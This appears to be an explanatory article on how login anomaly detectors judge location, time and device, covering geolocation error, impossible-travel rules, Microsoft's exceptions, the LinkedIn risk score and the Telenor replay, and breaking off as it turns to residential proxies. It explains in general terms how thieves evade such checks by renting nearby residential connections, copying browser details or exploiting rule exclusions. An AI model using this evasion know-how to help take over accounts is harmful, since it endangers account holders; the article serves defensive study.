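# Trust in location, time and user profile in anomaly detection: how attackers exploit it and whom it locks out

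## How login and intrusion detectors decide what is normal

Intrusion detection is the automated search for people who have got into an account, computer or network without permission. It has relied on two methods since the 1980s. Signature detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks, such as a particular malicious file or sequence of commands. Anomaly detection keeps a record of normal activity, called a baseline, and flags whatever differs from it, even if nobody has seen that attack before. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on the rules that security monitoring teams use, still divides the field this way.

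Login systems depend heavily on anomaly detection because passwords get stolen. A thief who types the right password matches no attack signature, so only the circumstances of the login can reveal the theft. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), saw catching such abuse as the promise of anomaly detection, but warned that an attacker might train the system to accept it as normal. A simpler problem is that most unusual activity is innocent, while a careful thief can imitate the user's normal behavior.

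Every detector evaluates new events using priors, which are assumptions about what is normal or safe. For logins, these priors concern place (a city, country or network the user has connected from before), time (the user's normal hours, and whether the user had enough time to travel between two login locations) and user profile (the device, the browser and the account's recorded habits). People write some priors as rules, and software learns others from past data.

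*Trackly* (Haque, Rahman and Sarker, 2026) uses hand-written rules to score logins on location, time and user profile. An unknown device adds 0.3 to the score, an unfamiliar country 0.2, an unusual hour 0.1 and an impossibly fast journey 0.4. The system marks a session as suspicious if it scores 0.5 or more. A customer who buys a new phone on a trip abroad and logs in late at night scores 0.6. A thief who uses her password on an unknown device, with a local connection and in the afternoon, scores 0.3, or 0 if the thief has also copied her browser's characteristics. These scores follow directly from the rules, but Haque and colleagues tested the system only on synthetic data, so their reported accuracy of 98.1% is weak evidence of how it would perform with real customers.

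Such rules can also rank whole countries. For *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) built a set of practice alerts from real ones at the University of North Carolina, Wilmington, and a playbook for judging them. The playbook rates Moscow and Beijing as cities of "High" concern, North American cities as "Low" and all others as "Medium", based on past attacks. A student who logs in while visiting family in Beijing therefore starts under more suspicion than an intruder in Chicago. Roden and Layman warned readers that people travel and that alerts should not be judged on location alone.

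Many services use risk-based authentication. They accept a low-scoring login on the password alone but respond to a high-scoring one with a challenge, which is a request for further proof, such as a code sent to a phone. A genuine user who cannot provide the proof is locked out of the account.

### From an IP address to a place

A service infers a user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. It looks the address up in a database, maintained by a specialist company, that gives each range of addresses a single location. The service can also look up the provider, because every large network has an autonomous system number, and public records link address ranges to these numbers and the numbers to organisations. A detector can therefore treat a login from a home broadband company differently from one from a data centre. Many services also use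 an IP reputation, a score based on earlier abuse from the address or network. Microsoft, for instance, treats an address as malicious if it produces many failed logins with invalid credentials.

The location is often badly wrong. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, checked four major databases against 37,302 observations in 175 countries, using measurement devices and schools whose coordinates they had. On fixed lines the median error was between 3 and 16 km, depending on the database. On mobile networks it was between 179 and 207 km. The continents differed just as sharply:

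| Continent | Locations wrong by more than 100 km (range across the four databases) |
|---|---|
| Africa | 66–72% |
| Asia | 53–61% |
| Oceania | 43–46% |
| Americas | 8–22% |
| Europe | 9–20% |

Some of the gap between continents probably comes from the sample. The measurement devices are concentrated in Europe and North America and are almost all on fixed lines, while the schools supply much of the data for poorer countries and nearly all of the mobile connections. Nabi and colleagues also discarded every address that appeared at more than one school. This makes the databases look more accurate, because a database with one location per address range must misplace such an address for at least one of the schools.

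The errors stem from how mobile networks assign addresses. About 70% of the mobile address ranges covered users more than 100 km apart, so no single location could have been accurate for all of them. Mobile companies commonly use carrier-grade NAT, which puts many subscribers behind one public IP address, and those subscribers may be spread over a wide region. The paid and free versions of one database had the same median error on mobile networks, 186 km.

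The databases are far more accurate about countries, and each put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong one. A rule about countries is therefore fairly reliable, but a rule about cities is not, at least for phone users and for much of Africa and Asia. Designers still write rules about cities. *About behavior types*, from Okta, which handles logins for other businesses, lists a default that treats a sign-in as coming from a new location if it is more than 20 km from the user's last 20 successful sign-ins. That radius fits the typical error on a fixed line, but the typical error on a phone is about ten times as large.

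### The impossible-travel check

The impossible-travel check is the clearest case of a prior that people have written by hand. It flags two logins too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. The rule needs one division:

speed = distance / time

The distance comes from the coordinates that the database gives for the two addresses. Haque and colleagues use the standard formula for the shortest path over a sphere, in which φ stands for latitude, λ for longitude and R for the Earth's radius of 6,371 km:

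distance = 2R · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

A limit of 1,000 km/h is a little above the 800 to 950 km/h of a commercial jet, which leaves some room for location errors. Okta's default is 805 km/h. Okta's *Add a velocity behavior* explains that the rule compares each successful sign-in with the previous one, and gives an example of impossible speed in which a user appears in New York and an hour later in Los Angeles.

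Suppose an account's owner logs in from London, and two hours later someone logs in with the same password from New York, 5,570 km away. Making that trip in two hours would require a speed of 5,570 / 2 = 2,785 km/h. No airliner flies that fast, so a check on travel speed rightly flags the second login.

Suppose the same thief instead connects two hours later through an address in London, 10 km from the victim. The calculated speed is then 10 / 2 = 5 km/h, a walking pace, and the login passes. The thief doesn't have to travel, only to rent a connection near the victim. Microsoft reported in 2023, in *Shifting tactics fuel surge in business email compromise*, that fraudsters were buying addresses for this purpose from residential proxies (services that pass a customer's traffic through someone else's home or mobile connection).

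The third case is a genuine customer on a phone. Mobile companies send their subscribers' traffic onto the internet through a limited number of exits, and a company may switch a phone from an exit in London to one in Edinburgh, 534 km away. If the customer logs in once through each exit, ten minutes apart, the apparent speed is 534 / (1/6), or about 3,200 km/h. The check flags the customer, who may have stayed in Leeds throughout, and calculates a higher speed than it did for the thief in New York.

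The rule can raise a false alarm even without a change of exit. Ten minutes at 1,000 km/h is 167 km, which is less than the median error that Nabi and colleagues found for mobile connections in each of the four databases. If a user switches from home Wi-Fi, which the database places correctly, to a mobile connection that it places 179 km away, and the two logins are ten minutes apart, the user appears to travel at 1,074 km/h.

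Security staff know these false alarms well. Roden and Layman's practice alerts include travellers whose laptop connects in London while their phone still goes through a carrier in Miami, people using a virtual private network (VPN, a service that sends traffic out through a server elsewhere), and people whose flights took slightly less time than usual. Human reviewers do not reliably recognise these alarms as false. Roden and Layman gave the alerts to 51 participants, and for the group that saw equal numbers of true and false alarms, they classed four of the phone cases as too hard.

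### How Microsoft's version learns a user's habits

Microsoft's current detector keeps the principle of the check but adds learned exceptions. According to the company's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies*, the software spends seven days learning a new user's pattern of activity. It then compares each session with the times, addresses and devices of users' activity over the past month. It ignores VPNs that it recognises and locations that other people in the same organisation regularly use.

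It also compares countries instead of coordinates, so two logins from the same country or neighbouring ones never raise an impossible-travel alert. The phone user whose exit moves from London to Edinburgh would trigger a simple speed rule but not this one. The choice makes sense because the databases rarely get the country wrong. However, a thief anywhere in Britain or a neighbouring country passes this check against a British victim without finding an IP address near the victim.

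Administrators can adjust the strictness with a slider. At the high setting, the software applies only Microsoft's built-in exceptions. At medium, it also exempts what is common for the individual user, such as a location where that person often works, and at low it also exempts what is common across the organisation. If administrators enter the address range of the company VPN, Microsoft excludes that range from the check, since the VPN's location is not the user's. The model therefore combines exceptions that people enter with ones that the software learns. Since June 2025, Microsoft has been moving its anomaly policies to a version that adapts its logic without any action by the customer.

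*Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022), a post by a Microsoft employee, describes how the software works. It groups a user's activity in each country into a "visit", along with the browsers and internet providers used there. When two visits imply impossible travel, the software first compares them and raises no alert if they are similar enough. Otherwise it checks each visit against the user's profile of places, devices and usual activities, and against signals from the login service, such as whether the user passed a second check or used a registered device. If both visits look normal, it drops the incident. This filtering, together with the removal of failed logins and other changes, cut false positives by almost 75%. The post gives no figure for hijacks that the filtering may have hidden.

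The login service also has related detections. One, which Microsoft calls "atypical travel", learns for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. Another looks for unfamiliar sign-in properties, including the address, network, location, device and browser. It stays off for at least five days while it learns a new user's habits, and may return to learning after a long period of inactivity. During that time it has no habits to compare a sign-in with, so neither the owner nor a thief can look unusual. Other detectors learn numerical weights for such properties, as the login score in the next section does.

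### Why most alerts are wrong

Detectors are designed to excuse unusual but genuine activity because attacks are so rare that even a low false positive rate can make most alerts wrong. The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine activity that it flags. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 logins, of which 100 are hijacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 90 of the hijacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine logins. Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 are correct, or about one in 112.

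Most people guess a far higher share, because they overlook how rare hijacks are to begin with. This is the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson brought it into intrusion detection by way of Bayes' theorem. In the notation of probability, with the example's numbers:

P(hijack | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

The second term in the denominator is far larger than the first. If the detector caught every hijack, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. If instead its false positive rate fell to 0.1%, the share would rise to about 8%. Axelsson concluded that, in general, false alarms rather than missed attacks limit how useful a detector can be.

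Axelsson's example was a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of intruders. Even if a detector catches every trace, two thirds of its alarms are genuine at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% are at 1 in 1,000. The false positive rates published for anomaly detectors at the time were too high by several orders of magnitude. Axelsson said that his figures for attacks were assumptions. His evidence on how people respond to false alarms came from settings such as power stations and ships, and suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

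Later measurements support his claim. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), studied 115 million network alerts over four years at an American supercomputing centre. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, and 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. 49% were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. The centre runs an unusually open network and its alerts came from written rules, so the exact shares will not apply to a login service. But in *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report that security staff elsewhere also attributed most of their false positives to legitimate behaviour in the organisation.

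Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why it is hard to solve this problem by having a detector learn from more data. Machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its training examples. An anomaly detector learns from normal activity and must treat anything that does not resemble it as suspect, which works only if the examples cover nearly everything that normal activity can be. Sommer and Paxson called this the closed-world assumption, and real network traffic is too varied to satisfy it. They added that mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in applications such as product recommendation, that good training data is scarce, and that analysts need more explanation than "unusual" before they can act on an alert. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still cites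 these objections, alongside Axelsson's, as grounds for trying a different design.

In the simulated company logs of *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a reorganisation, a holiday and the launch of a new service raised a baseline detector's false positives from 317 to 393 a day. A method that raised an alert only when several unusual signs appeared together went from 30 to 35. In another simulation, described in *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* (2026), a traffic-volume detector with a conventional threshold caught 2.5% of a carefully paced stream of bot traffic. Catching 90% required a threshold so low that the detector also flagged 68% of normal traffic.

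Under these conditions, trusting familiar logins is the easiest improvement a designer can make. Nearly all logins from a known device or a usual city are genuine, as nearly all logins are, so exempting them removes many false alarms. Suppose these exemptions cut false alerts in the worked example by 75%, as Microsoft's detector did, leaving about 2,500, but also hid 20 of the 90 hijacks the detector used to catch. The share of correct alerts would still triple, to 2.7%, and the detector would seem better to the staff who read them. The 20 hijacks would raise no alert, so they would be missing from the record the staff use to judge the detector.

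Exceptions also tend to stay in place. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Most of these rules describe suspicious behaviour on computers rather than check logins, but their maintainers also face many false alarms and respond by writing exceptions. They added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. Exceptions did not last measurably longer or shorter when the rule was the collection's only cover against a given technique. By choosing a suitable filename, an attacker with no special privileges can exploit 64.1% of the exceptions that excuse a program by its name or location on disk.

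## A statistical login score tested at LinkedIn and Telenor

In a hand-written login rule, a person chooses the points. A service with records of many past logins can instead estimate them by counting how often each user, and everyone else, has connected from a given network or browser. Several large websites already did this by 2016 but kept their methods secret. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) reported the first public test, which used data from LinkedIn.

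Their formula has since become a standard model of risk-based authentication in research. Wiefling, Tolsdorf and Lo Iacono (2021), in *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems*, name Amazon, Google and LinkedIn among the services known to use the formula. It expresses trust in familiar circumstances as a product of a few probabilities, so it is fairly easy to work out what a thief has to copy and which changes count against a genuine user.

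### From a likelihood ratio to a score

The score matters only once someone has entered the right password. Let u stand for the account and x for the circumstances of the login, such as the IP address and the browser. The service wants to know how much likelier an attack is than a genuine login, given both. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(attack | x, u) / P(genuine | x, u) = [p(x, u | attack) / p(x, u | genuine)] × [P(attack) / P(genuine)]

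The last bracket is the base rate of attacks. It is the same for every login, so it doesn't affect which logins look most suspicious, and Freeman and colleagues fold it into the threshold. That leaves the likelihood ratio, p(x, u | attack) / p(x, u | genuine). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more attacks at the same false positive rate than comparing this ratio with a threshold. This holds only if the service knows the probabilities exactly, and in practice it has to estimate them.

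The estimates are hard to make because most accounts have never been attacked and most users have logged in only a few times. No service can count how often thieves have attacked a particular account from a particular address. Freeman and colleagues therefore make two simplifying assumptions.

One assumption is that the circumstances of a thief's login do not depend on the victim, so that p(x | u, attack) = p(x | attack). This is reasonable for someone working through a long list of stolen passwords, but false for the fraudsters Microsoft described, who buy a connection near each victim.

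The other assumption is that the features are independent of each other, so the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue, since mobile browsers tend to appear on mobile networks. A user who switches from a laptop to a phone changes browser and network together, and multiplying the probabilities counts that one change twice.

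A final step uses Bayes' theorem again, to replace p(x | attack) with quantities that a service can look up. With k numbering the features, and a constant dropped into the threshold, the result is:

score = ∏ₖ [ p(attack | xₖ) × p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | u) ] × p(u | attack) / p(u)

*Who are you?*, the slides for the conference talk (Jain, Freeman and colleagues, 2016), describes the terms in plain words. The probability p(attack | x) is a reputation score, for example for an IP address. The fraction p(x) / p(x | u) compares how common a feature value is among all logins with how common it is in this user's history. In the user term, p(u | attack) stands for the account's value to an attacker, and p(u) is the user's share of all genuine logins.

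As a side effect, the user term gives higher scores to people who log in less often. Suppose a service has 1 million users and 4 million past logins, and assumes that thieves are equally likely to attack any account. A user with 40 past logins has a user term of (1/1,000,000) / (40/4,000,000) = 0.1, and a user with two has a term of 2. The occasional user's score is therefore 20 times as high before the service considers the address or the browser.

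### Addresses the user has never had before

People often get new IP addresses. If a user has never logged in from an address, p(x | u) is zero and the formula divides by zero. Freeman and colleagues solve this with smoothing, a technique from language modelling, where unseen words cause the same problem. Smoothing takes a little probability from recorded events and reserves it for events that have not happened yet. With N logins on record and an allowance for M unseen addresses, each unseen address gets a probability of 1 / (N + M).

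Used alone, this would treat a new address from the user's own provider like one on another continent. The estimate therefore backs off from a new address to the service's figures for the provider. If the provider is also new, it uses the figures for the country, and if the country is new too, it uses the figures for all logins.

In Freeman and colleagues' example, the history contains nine logins from nine addresses, three of them with the same provider. Each known address has a probability of 1/9. If the service allows for one unseen address at that provider, a new address there has a probability of 1/4 × 3/9 = 1/12. An address in a country not in the history has a probability of 1/18.

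The score's designers thought this far too lenient, because a login from a new country was still half as probable as one from a familiar address. Their experience at LinkedIn suggested a much larger difference in risk. They replaced the allowance of one unseen address with an allowance equal to the number of addresses already seen in each network or country, which makes unfamiliar places much less probable. At a false positive rate of 10%, this change raised the detection rate from 43% to 88%. Although the score learns from data, its designers set this prior about foreign countries by hand.

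### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose that a home broadband provider carries 30% of all logins to a service and 80% of one victim's. Leaving reputation and the user term aside, a login through this provider scores

0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

whoever is connecting. The victim gets this score at home, and so does a thief who has rented a connection from the same provider.

Now suppose that the victim moves house and switches to a provider with 10% of all logins. She has never used it, so smoothing gives it a probability of, say, 2% for her. Her score becomes

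0.10 / 0.02 = 5

which is about 13 times as suspicious as the thief's. Any threshold between 0.375 and 5 challenges the customer and admits the thief.

The score works much better against a thief who makes no effort to resemble the victim. If the thief connects through a foreign provider that carries 0.5% of all logins and has a smoothed probability of 0.01% for this victim, the result is 0.005 / 0.0001 = 50. The method can catch such thieves, who are the majority of attackers on most services.

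The reputation term multiplies these figures by the share of the network's logins that are attacks. Suppose that share is 1 in 1,000 for an ordinary provider and 1 in 100 for a provider with a bad record. The customer's score is then 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 if her new provider is an ordinary one, and 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 if it has the bad record. The tenfold increase comes entirely from other people's abuse of the network.

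A service can apply the same term to a country, which raises the score of everyone who connects from there. Roden and Layman did this by hand in their playbook when they rated Moscow and Beijing "High". A long history on the network offsets the penalty, because a large p(x | u) lowers the score. New customers and those who have just arrived in the country have no such history.

### The LinkedIn test

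Freeman and colleagues built the login histories from six months of successful LinkedIn logins in 2014 and tested the score on the first half of 2015. They used two features, the IP address and the user agent (a line of text giving the browser's name, version and operating system). The test data contained about 300,000 genuine logins, accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as hijacked, and the login attempts from one attack by a botnet (a network of infected computers under one person's control).

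For comparison, the researchers tested the simplest location rule, which flags any login from a country that is new for the user. It would have stopped 99% of the botnet's attempts. But it would have caught only about 7% of the account takeovers, because 93.3% of those logins came from a country in the victim's history. It would also have flagged about 4% of genuine logins, since 96.3% of them came from a country in the user's history.

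The score did far better, with an AUC of 0.96. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine login, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine logins, the score caught 89% of the labelled attacks. The address alone caught 44%, and the user agent alone caught 47%. Multiplying them as in the formula caught 75%. To reach 89%, the researchers used known takeovers to learn how much weight to give each term.

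The 89% combines results for two kinds of attack. The score caught 95% of the botnet's attempts, slightly fewer than the country rule, and 77% of the hijacked accounts, which are a harder test because those thieves had already got past LinkedIn's existing defences. Part of the improvement over the country rule comes from flagging more than twice as many genuine users.

A false positive rate of 10% would be unworkable for a team that reads alerts. In a million logins with 100 hijacks, the system would flag about 100,000 genuine logins to catch 89 hijacks. A login service can tolerate this rate because it sends most of those users an automatic challenge, without involving an analyst. Freeman and colleagues call the 10% arbitrary and leave the choice to each business. The challenges burden users, some of whom cannot complete them, as Google's experience in a later section shows.

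The researchers also simulated four attackers, each with the right password. The password-only attacker runs a simple script from a hosting company. The botnet attacker varies its IP addresses and browsers. To lower the score, the "researching" attacker looks up the victim's country and connects from there, and the "phishing" attacker also copies the victim's exact user agent, which a fake login page can record. The table gives the share of attacks that the score caught at a false positive rate of 10%, with LinkedIn's reputation scores and with every reputation set to the same value.

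| Attack | With reputation scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Password-only (simulated) | 100% | 99% |
| Botnet (simulated) | 99% | 97% |
| Researching (simulated) | 99% | 80% |
| Phishing (simulated) | 74% | 19% |
| Botnet (real) | 95% | 99% |
| Hijacked accounts (real) | 77% | 60% |

The reputation scores provided nearly all the protection against a thief who copies the browser and connects from the right country. The simulation picked each thief's address in proportion to the address's risk, so most of these thieves had connections that LinkedIn already regarded as bad. A thief with a clean home connection would probably do better than the 74% suggests. The results for the real botnet also hint at this. Its addresses or browsers had no particularly bad record, and the score caught more of it with the reputation scores switched off.

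Freeman and colleagues argued that a thief who can copy both features gains nothing more from knowing the formula. They did not test poisoning and left it to future work. They mentioned that an attacker could build a good reputation for an address by logging in from it to accounts created for the purpose, but they thought the login history would be hard to manipulate.

### The Telenor replay

The LinkedIn test did not examine what the score is like to use over many months. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Pump Up Password Security!*, using a year of logins at Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company whose customers used the login service to reach cloud storage and billing information. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, 12.5 million of them successful, between February 2020 and February 2021.

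The researchers replayed the successful logins in order. For each one, they restored the history as it stood at that moment, calculated the score from the address and user agent, and recorded whether the user would have faced a challenge. In most runs they left out reputation, which reduces p(x | attack) to p(x), so the formula treats an attacker as a random other customer.

They set the thresholds with four models of attacker, all of whom know the password:

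- The naive attacker connects from anywhere in the world.
- The VPN attacker knows the victim's country and uses an address there, with a popular browser.
- The targeted attacker knows the victim's location, device and browser, and imitates them.
- The very targeted attacker has everything that can be gathered about the victim, perhaps including access to the victim's device or network.

The addresses for the naive, VPN and targeted attackers came from failed logins at Telenor that also matched a public list of attack addresses. For the very targeted attacker, the researchers replayed 87 real takeovers that Telenor's security team had detected.

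The next table shows how often the median genuine user with 12 logins on record would have faced a challenge. A value of 6 means one challenge every six logins.

| Attacks caught | Naive | VPN | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | no challenge | 12 | 12 |

These detection rates are much higher than the 74% for LinkedIn's phishing attacker because Telenor's attackers were easier to detect. The phishing attacker had the victim's own user agent. Telenor's targeted attacker chose from the addresses and browsers most common among failed logins in Norway, which often differ from the victim's.

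The real takeovers were much harder to separate from genuine logins. To catch 68 of the 87, the service would have had to challenge the median user at two of 12 logins. Catching 72 would have required challenges at seven of 12, and catching 78 would have required one at every login. These figures leave out any takeover that Telenor's own team missed, and a thief who resembled the victim closely enough to deceive the team would probably have had a low score too.

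Wiefling and colleagues conclude that the method rarely bothers genuine users. That is fair for someone with 12 logins on record, but most Telenor customers never reached 12. The median user logged in twice during the year, and the mean was 3.8. With four logins on record, the median user was challenged at every second login if the service was set to catch 99% of VPN or targeted attackers, and at every fourth login if it was set to catch 90% to 98%.

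The burden also depended on how often people used the service. At a setting that caught 99% of VPN and targeted attackers, daily users were challenged at about every fourth login, and people who logged in weekly or less often were challenged almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues attribute this to changes between logins, such as a browser update, a new phone or a new IP address. The user term also contributes, because it gives people with few logins a higher score from the start.

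Nearly half of Telenor's users logged in less than once a month. The researchers think these users will tolerate a challenge at each login, but warn that someone who has not expected one for months may be unable to complete it. Giving them the same experience as daily users would have meant lowering the detection rate for targeted attackers from 99.5% to 97%, which would let six times as many of those attackers through.

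A more flexible solution is to vary the threshold with the length of a user's login history. Scores fall as logins accumulate, so a fixed threshold challenges newcomers most. Wiefling and colleagues trained a simple regression model to start the threshold high and lower it as the history grew. With the model trained on the first 100,000 logins, the median user was never challenged at more than half of logins, even with over 99% of targeted attackers caught. However, the share of targeted attackers caught ranged from 86% to more than 99%, depending on which stretch of the year the training data came from.

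The formula does allow much finer threshold adjustments than cruder scores. The researchers also tested a model that checks only whether each feature exactly matches something in the user's history. It has so few possible scores that moving the threshold by one step lowered the detection rate for one type of attacker from about 96% to 53%. Freeman's score is finer-grained because it also uses how common each value is among other people.

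The score needs a long login history, though. When Wiefling and colleagues kept less than six months of logins and aimed to detect at least 99% of targeted attackers, even daily users faced a challenge at almost every login. They recommend keeping six to 12 months of history, or three months if the goal is to stop only naive attackers.

In their study of privacy, Wiefling and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained such a store could try to reproduce users' feature values and take over accounts on a large scale. They suggest that services store scrambled versions of the values, since the formula only checks whether two values are the same.

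### Attacks from abroad and attacks that succeed

Wiefling and colleagues found that 97% (2.2 million) of the attacks they identified at Telenor came from a country other than the victim's. Distrusting foreign logins is therefore an effective first filter, and the researchers point out that stopping naive attackers already prevents most attacks.

Telenor's figure counts attempts, while LinkedIn's finding that 93% of hijacked accounts had logins from a familiar country counts successes, which is why the two seem to conflict. LinkedIn already used a country check, so most thieves who got through had passed it. A service that judges the check by how many attempts it blocks will rate it highly but learn little about attacks from the victim's own country, of which Telenor had 58,000.

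### Why data on past attacks can backfire

The reputation term was essential at LinkedIn, but when Wiefling and colleagues added attack data to the Telenor score, the results mostly got worse. They first used the number of failed logins on an account as a sign that thieves were interested in it. This made the 87 real takeovers easier to detect, probably because thieves had tried those accounts before. But to detect the same share of naive, VPN and targeted attackers, the service had to challenge more genuine users, because accounts with no earlier attacks now looked safer than they were.

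Wiefling and colleagues then added a term for how often each address, browser or other feature value had appeared in failed logins. Genuine users faced more challenges as a result, whichever of the four types of attacker was tested. Thieves tend to choose popular browsers, so the term raised the risk score of every genuine user of a popular browser and made a thief with an unusual one look less suspicious by comparison. The researchers advise services to use attack data with caution or not at all.

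The way Wiefling and colleagues calculated the reputation score may explain much of the conflict with LinkedIn's results. A reputation score is supposed to be the share of logins with a given value that are attacks. They describe theirs as the number of times the value occurred in failed logins, which is high for any popular value. If 60% of customers and 60% of thieves use Chrome, knowing that someone uses Chrome doesn't help identify thieves, but Chrome still gets a high count. The Telenor result is good evidence against this shortcut, but weaker evidence against reputation scores built from investigated abuse, as LinkedIn's were.

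### Login hour and weekday

Neither test used the hour of login, although Telenor recorded it. The evidence on login hour comes from a much smaller study, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono's *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021). They recorded 247 features of 9,555 logins by 780 medical students at a German e-learning site over almost two years, then tested which features helped distinguish genuine students from simulated thieves.

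The researchers' measure was the average thief's score divided by the average student's. Adding the hour of login to the IP address raised this ratio by 0.23, and adding weekday and hour combined raised it by 0.15. The user agent, broken down into browser, operating system and device type, raised it by 10.33. Both time features passed their tests for usefulness but were weak.

The students' habits help to explain why. By the study's measure of variety, an average student's logins were about as spread out as if they fell evenly over five hours of the day, compared with about 17 hours for the whole site. A thief who picks a busy hour therefore has a reasonable chance of matching one of the victim's usual hours. Weekday and hour together make 168 slots, and the median student logged in only nine times, so many genuine logins fell in a slot that was new for that student.

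Wiefling and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a thief would have to find out the victim's usual login times to the day and hour, which takes effort, especially on a site that people do not use daily. But their simulated thieves used other students' login times, so the test does not show how well the login hour exposes a thief who works in a distant time zone and doesn't adjust for it. A thief who does adjust only has to wait until it is afternoon for the victim. The check also fails a legitimate student who logs in at three in the morning to revise for an exam.

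The interval between logins is harder to copy, because the victim visits a fake login page only once. Freeman and colleagues looked at it briefly in the LinkedIn data and found it of little use because the intervals before attacks and before genuine logins were very similar.

### What one Norwegian service cannot show

Telenor's data comes from one rich country, Norway, and the number of users equals about two thirds of the country's population. Wiefling and colleagues caution that login habits differ elsewhere. In rural Myanmar, people rely on staff at mobile phone shops to set up their online accounts, which means many accounts are created over the same internet connection. A detector trained on Norwegian data could easily flag such a shop as a fraud operation.

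The replay also calculates only who would have faced a challenge, so it doesn't measure who would have passed. Because the simulated thieves used addresses from a list of known attackers, the replay provides little evidence about thieves whose addresses aren't on such a list. The researchers propose one further signal, the time a message takes to travel to the user's device and back, which the next section covers.

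### Scores since 2025

Freeman's formula judges each login on its own. Freeman and colleagues suspected that this wasted information, because attacks come in campaigns and a login that closely resembles a recent attack probably belongs to it. Banks have since built scores around that idea. In *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection*, Nayebi Kerdabadi and Byron (2025) linked more than 100 million sessions at Capital One, an American bank, by shared account, device or IP address. A model trained on these links raised the AUC by 6.38% and more than halved customer friction.

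*Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (2026) adds the overall state of fraud at the time to such links. On more than 130 million high-risk sessions at a large American financial institution, its model reduced customer friction by 44% and caught 25% more fraud than the system in use. So banks can apparently spare many genuine customers without letting more thieves in. However, linking by address carries a risk, because a customer who shares an address with a fraudster is now directly connected to the fraud, whereas the older score used only the network's general record.

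More elaborate models do not always detect attacks better than simple ones. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at the bank Wells Fargo that compares each login with baselines for the user, the device and the user's colleagues. The researchers tested a reduced version on public data from the Los Alamos laboratory, which includes intrusions by a red team (people who attack a network to test it). Its AUC was 0.73, while two simple comparison methods reached 0.76, so the researchers do not claim that the system detects attacks better than existing approaches.

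Other recent work deals with the threshold. Sasikumar and Nagarajan (2026), in *A hybrid machine learning and explainable AI framework for optimizing risk-based authentication*, let software sort logins into low, medium and high risk and then adjust the boundaries. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) bases the decision to accept, challenge or reject a login on expected cost, including the user's inconvenience.

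Suppose, using invented figures, that a takeover costs £500, and that a challenge always stops a thief but costs 50p in time and annoyance. Accepting a login with attack probability p has an expected cost of £500 × p, so a challenge is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.1%. If one genuine user in 100 cannot complete the challenge, and losing the account costs that person £100, the average cost of a challenge rises to £1.50 and the threshold rises to 0.3%. A service that ignores the cost of lockouts will set the threshold too low and challenge too many people.

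## Residential proxies and the end of the local-address assumption

The travel check and the statistical score both treat a connection from the user's own area or provider as less suspicious. The fraudsters in Microsoft's 2023 report were paying for such connections. They specialised in business email compromise, in which someone takes over or imitates a work email account, often to redirect a payment. Some used BulletProftLink, a criminal service that sold templates and hosting for this fraud and supplied each victim's password and IP address. A fraudster could use the address to estimate the victim's location, then rent a home connection in the same area from a residential proxy service.

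The login then came from the right area and raised no impossible-travel alert. Microsoft saw the tactic most often among attackers in Asia and one Eastern European country, whose own connections would have stood out. One company had 100 million addresses, and its customers could switch between them every second.

Microsoft did not say how many of the frauds used a local address. The losses it quoted, over $2.7 billion from more than 21,000 complaints to the FBI, cover all business email fraud. For logins, it recommended a second proof of identity, which makes an account harder to take over regardless of the address the attacker connects from.

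### How a proxy network gets its devices

A residential proxy company needs code running on devices in other people's homes. Each device is called an exit because customers' traffic reaches the open internet through it.

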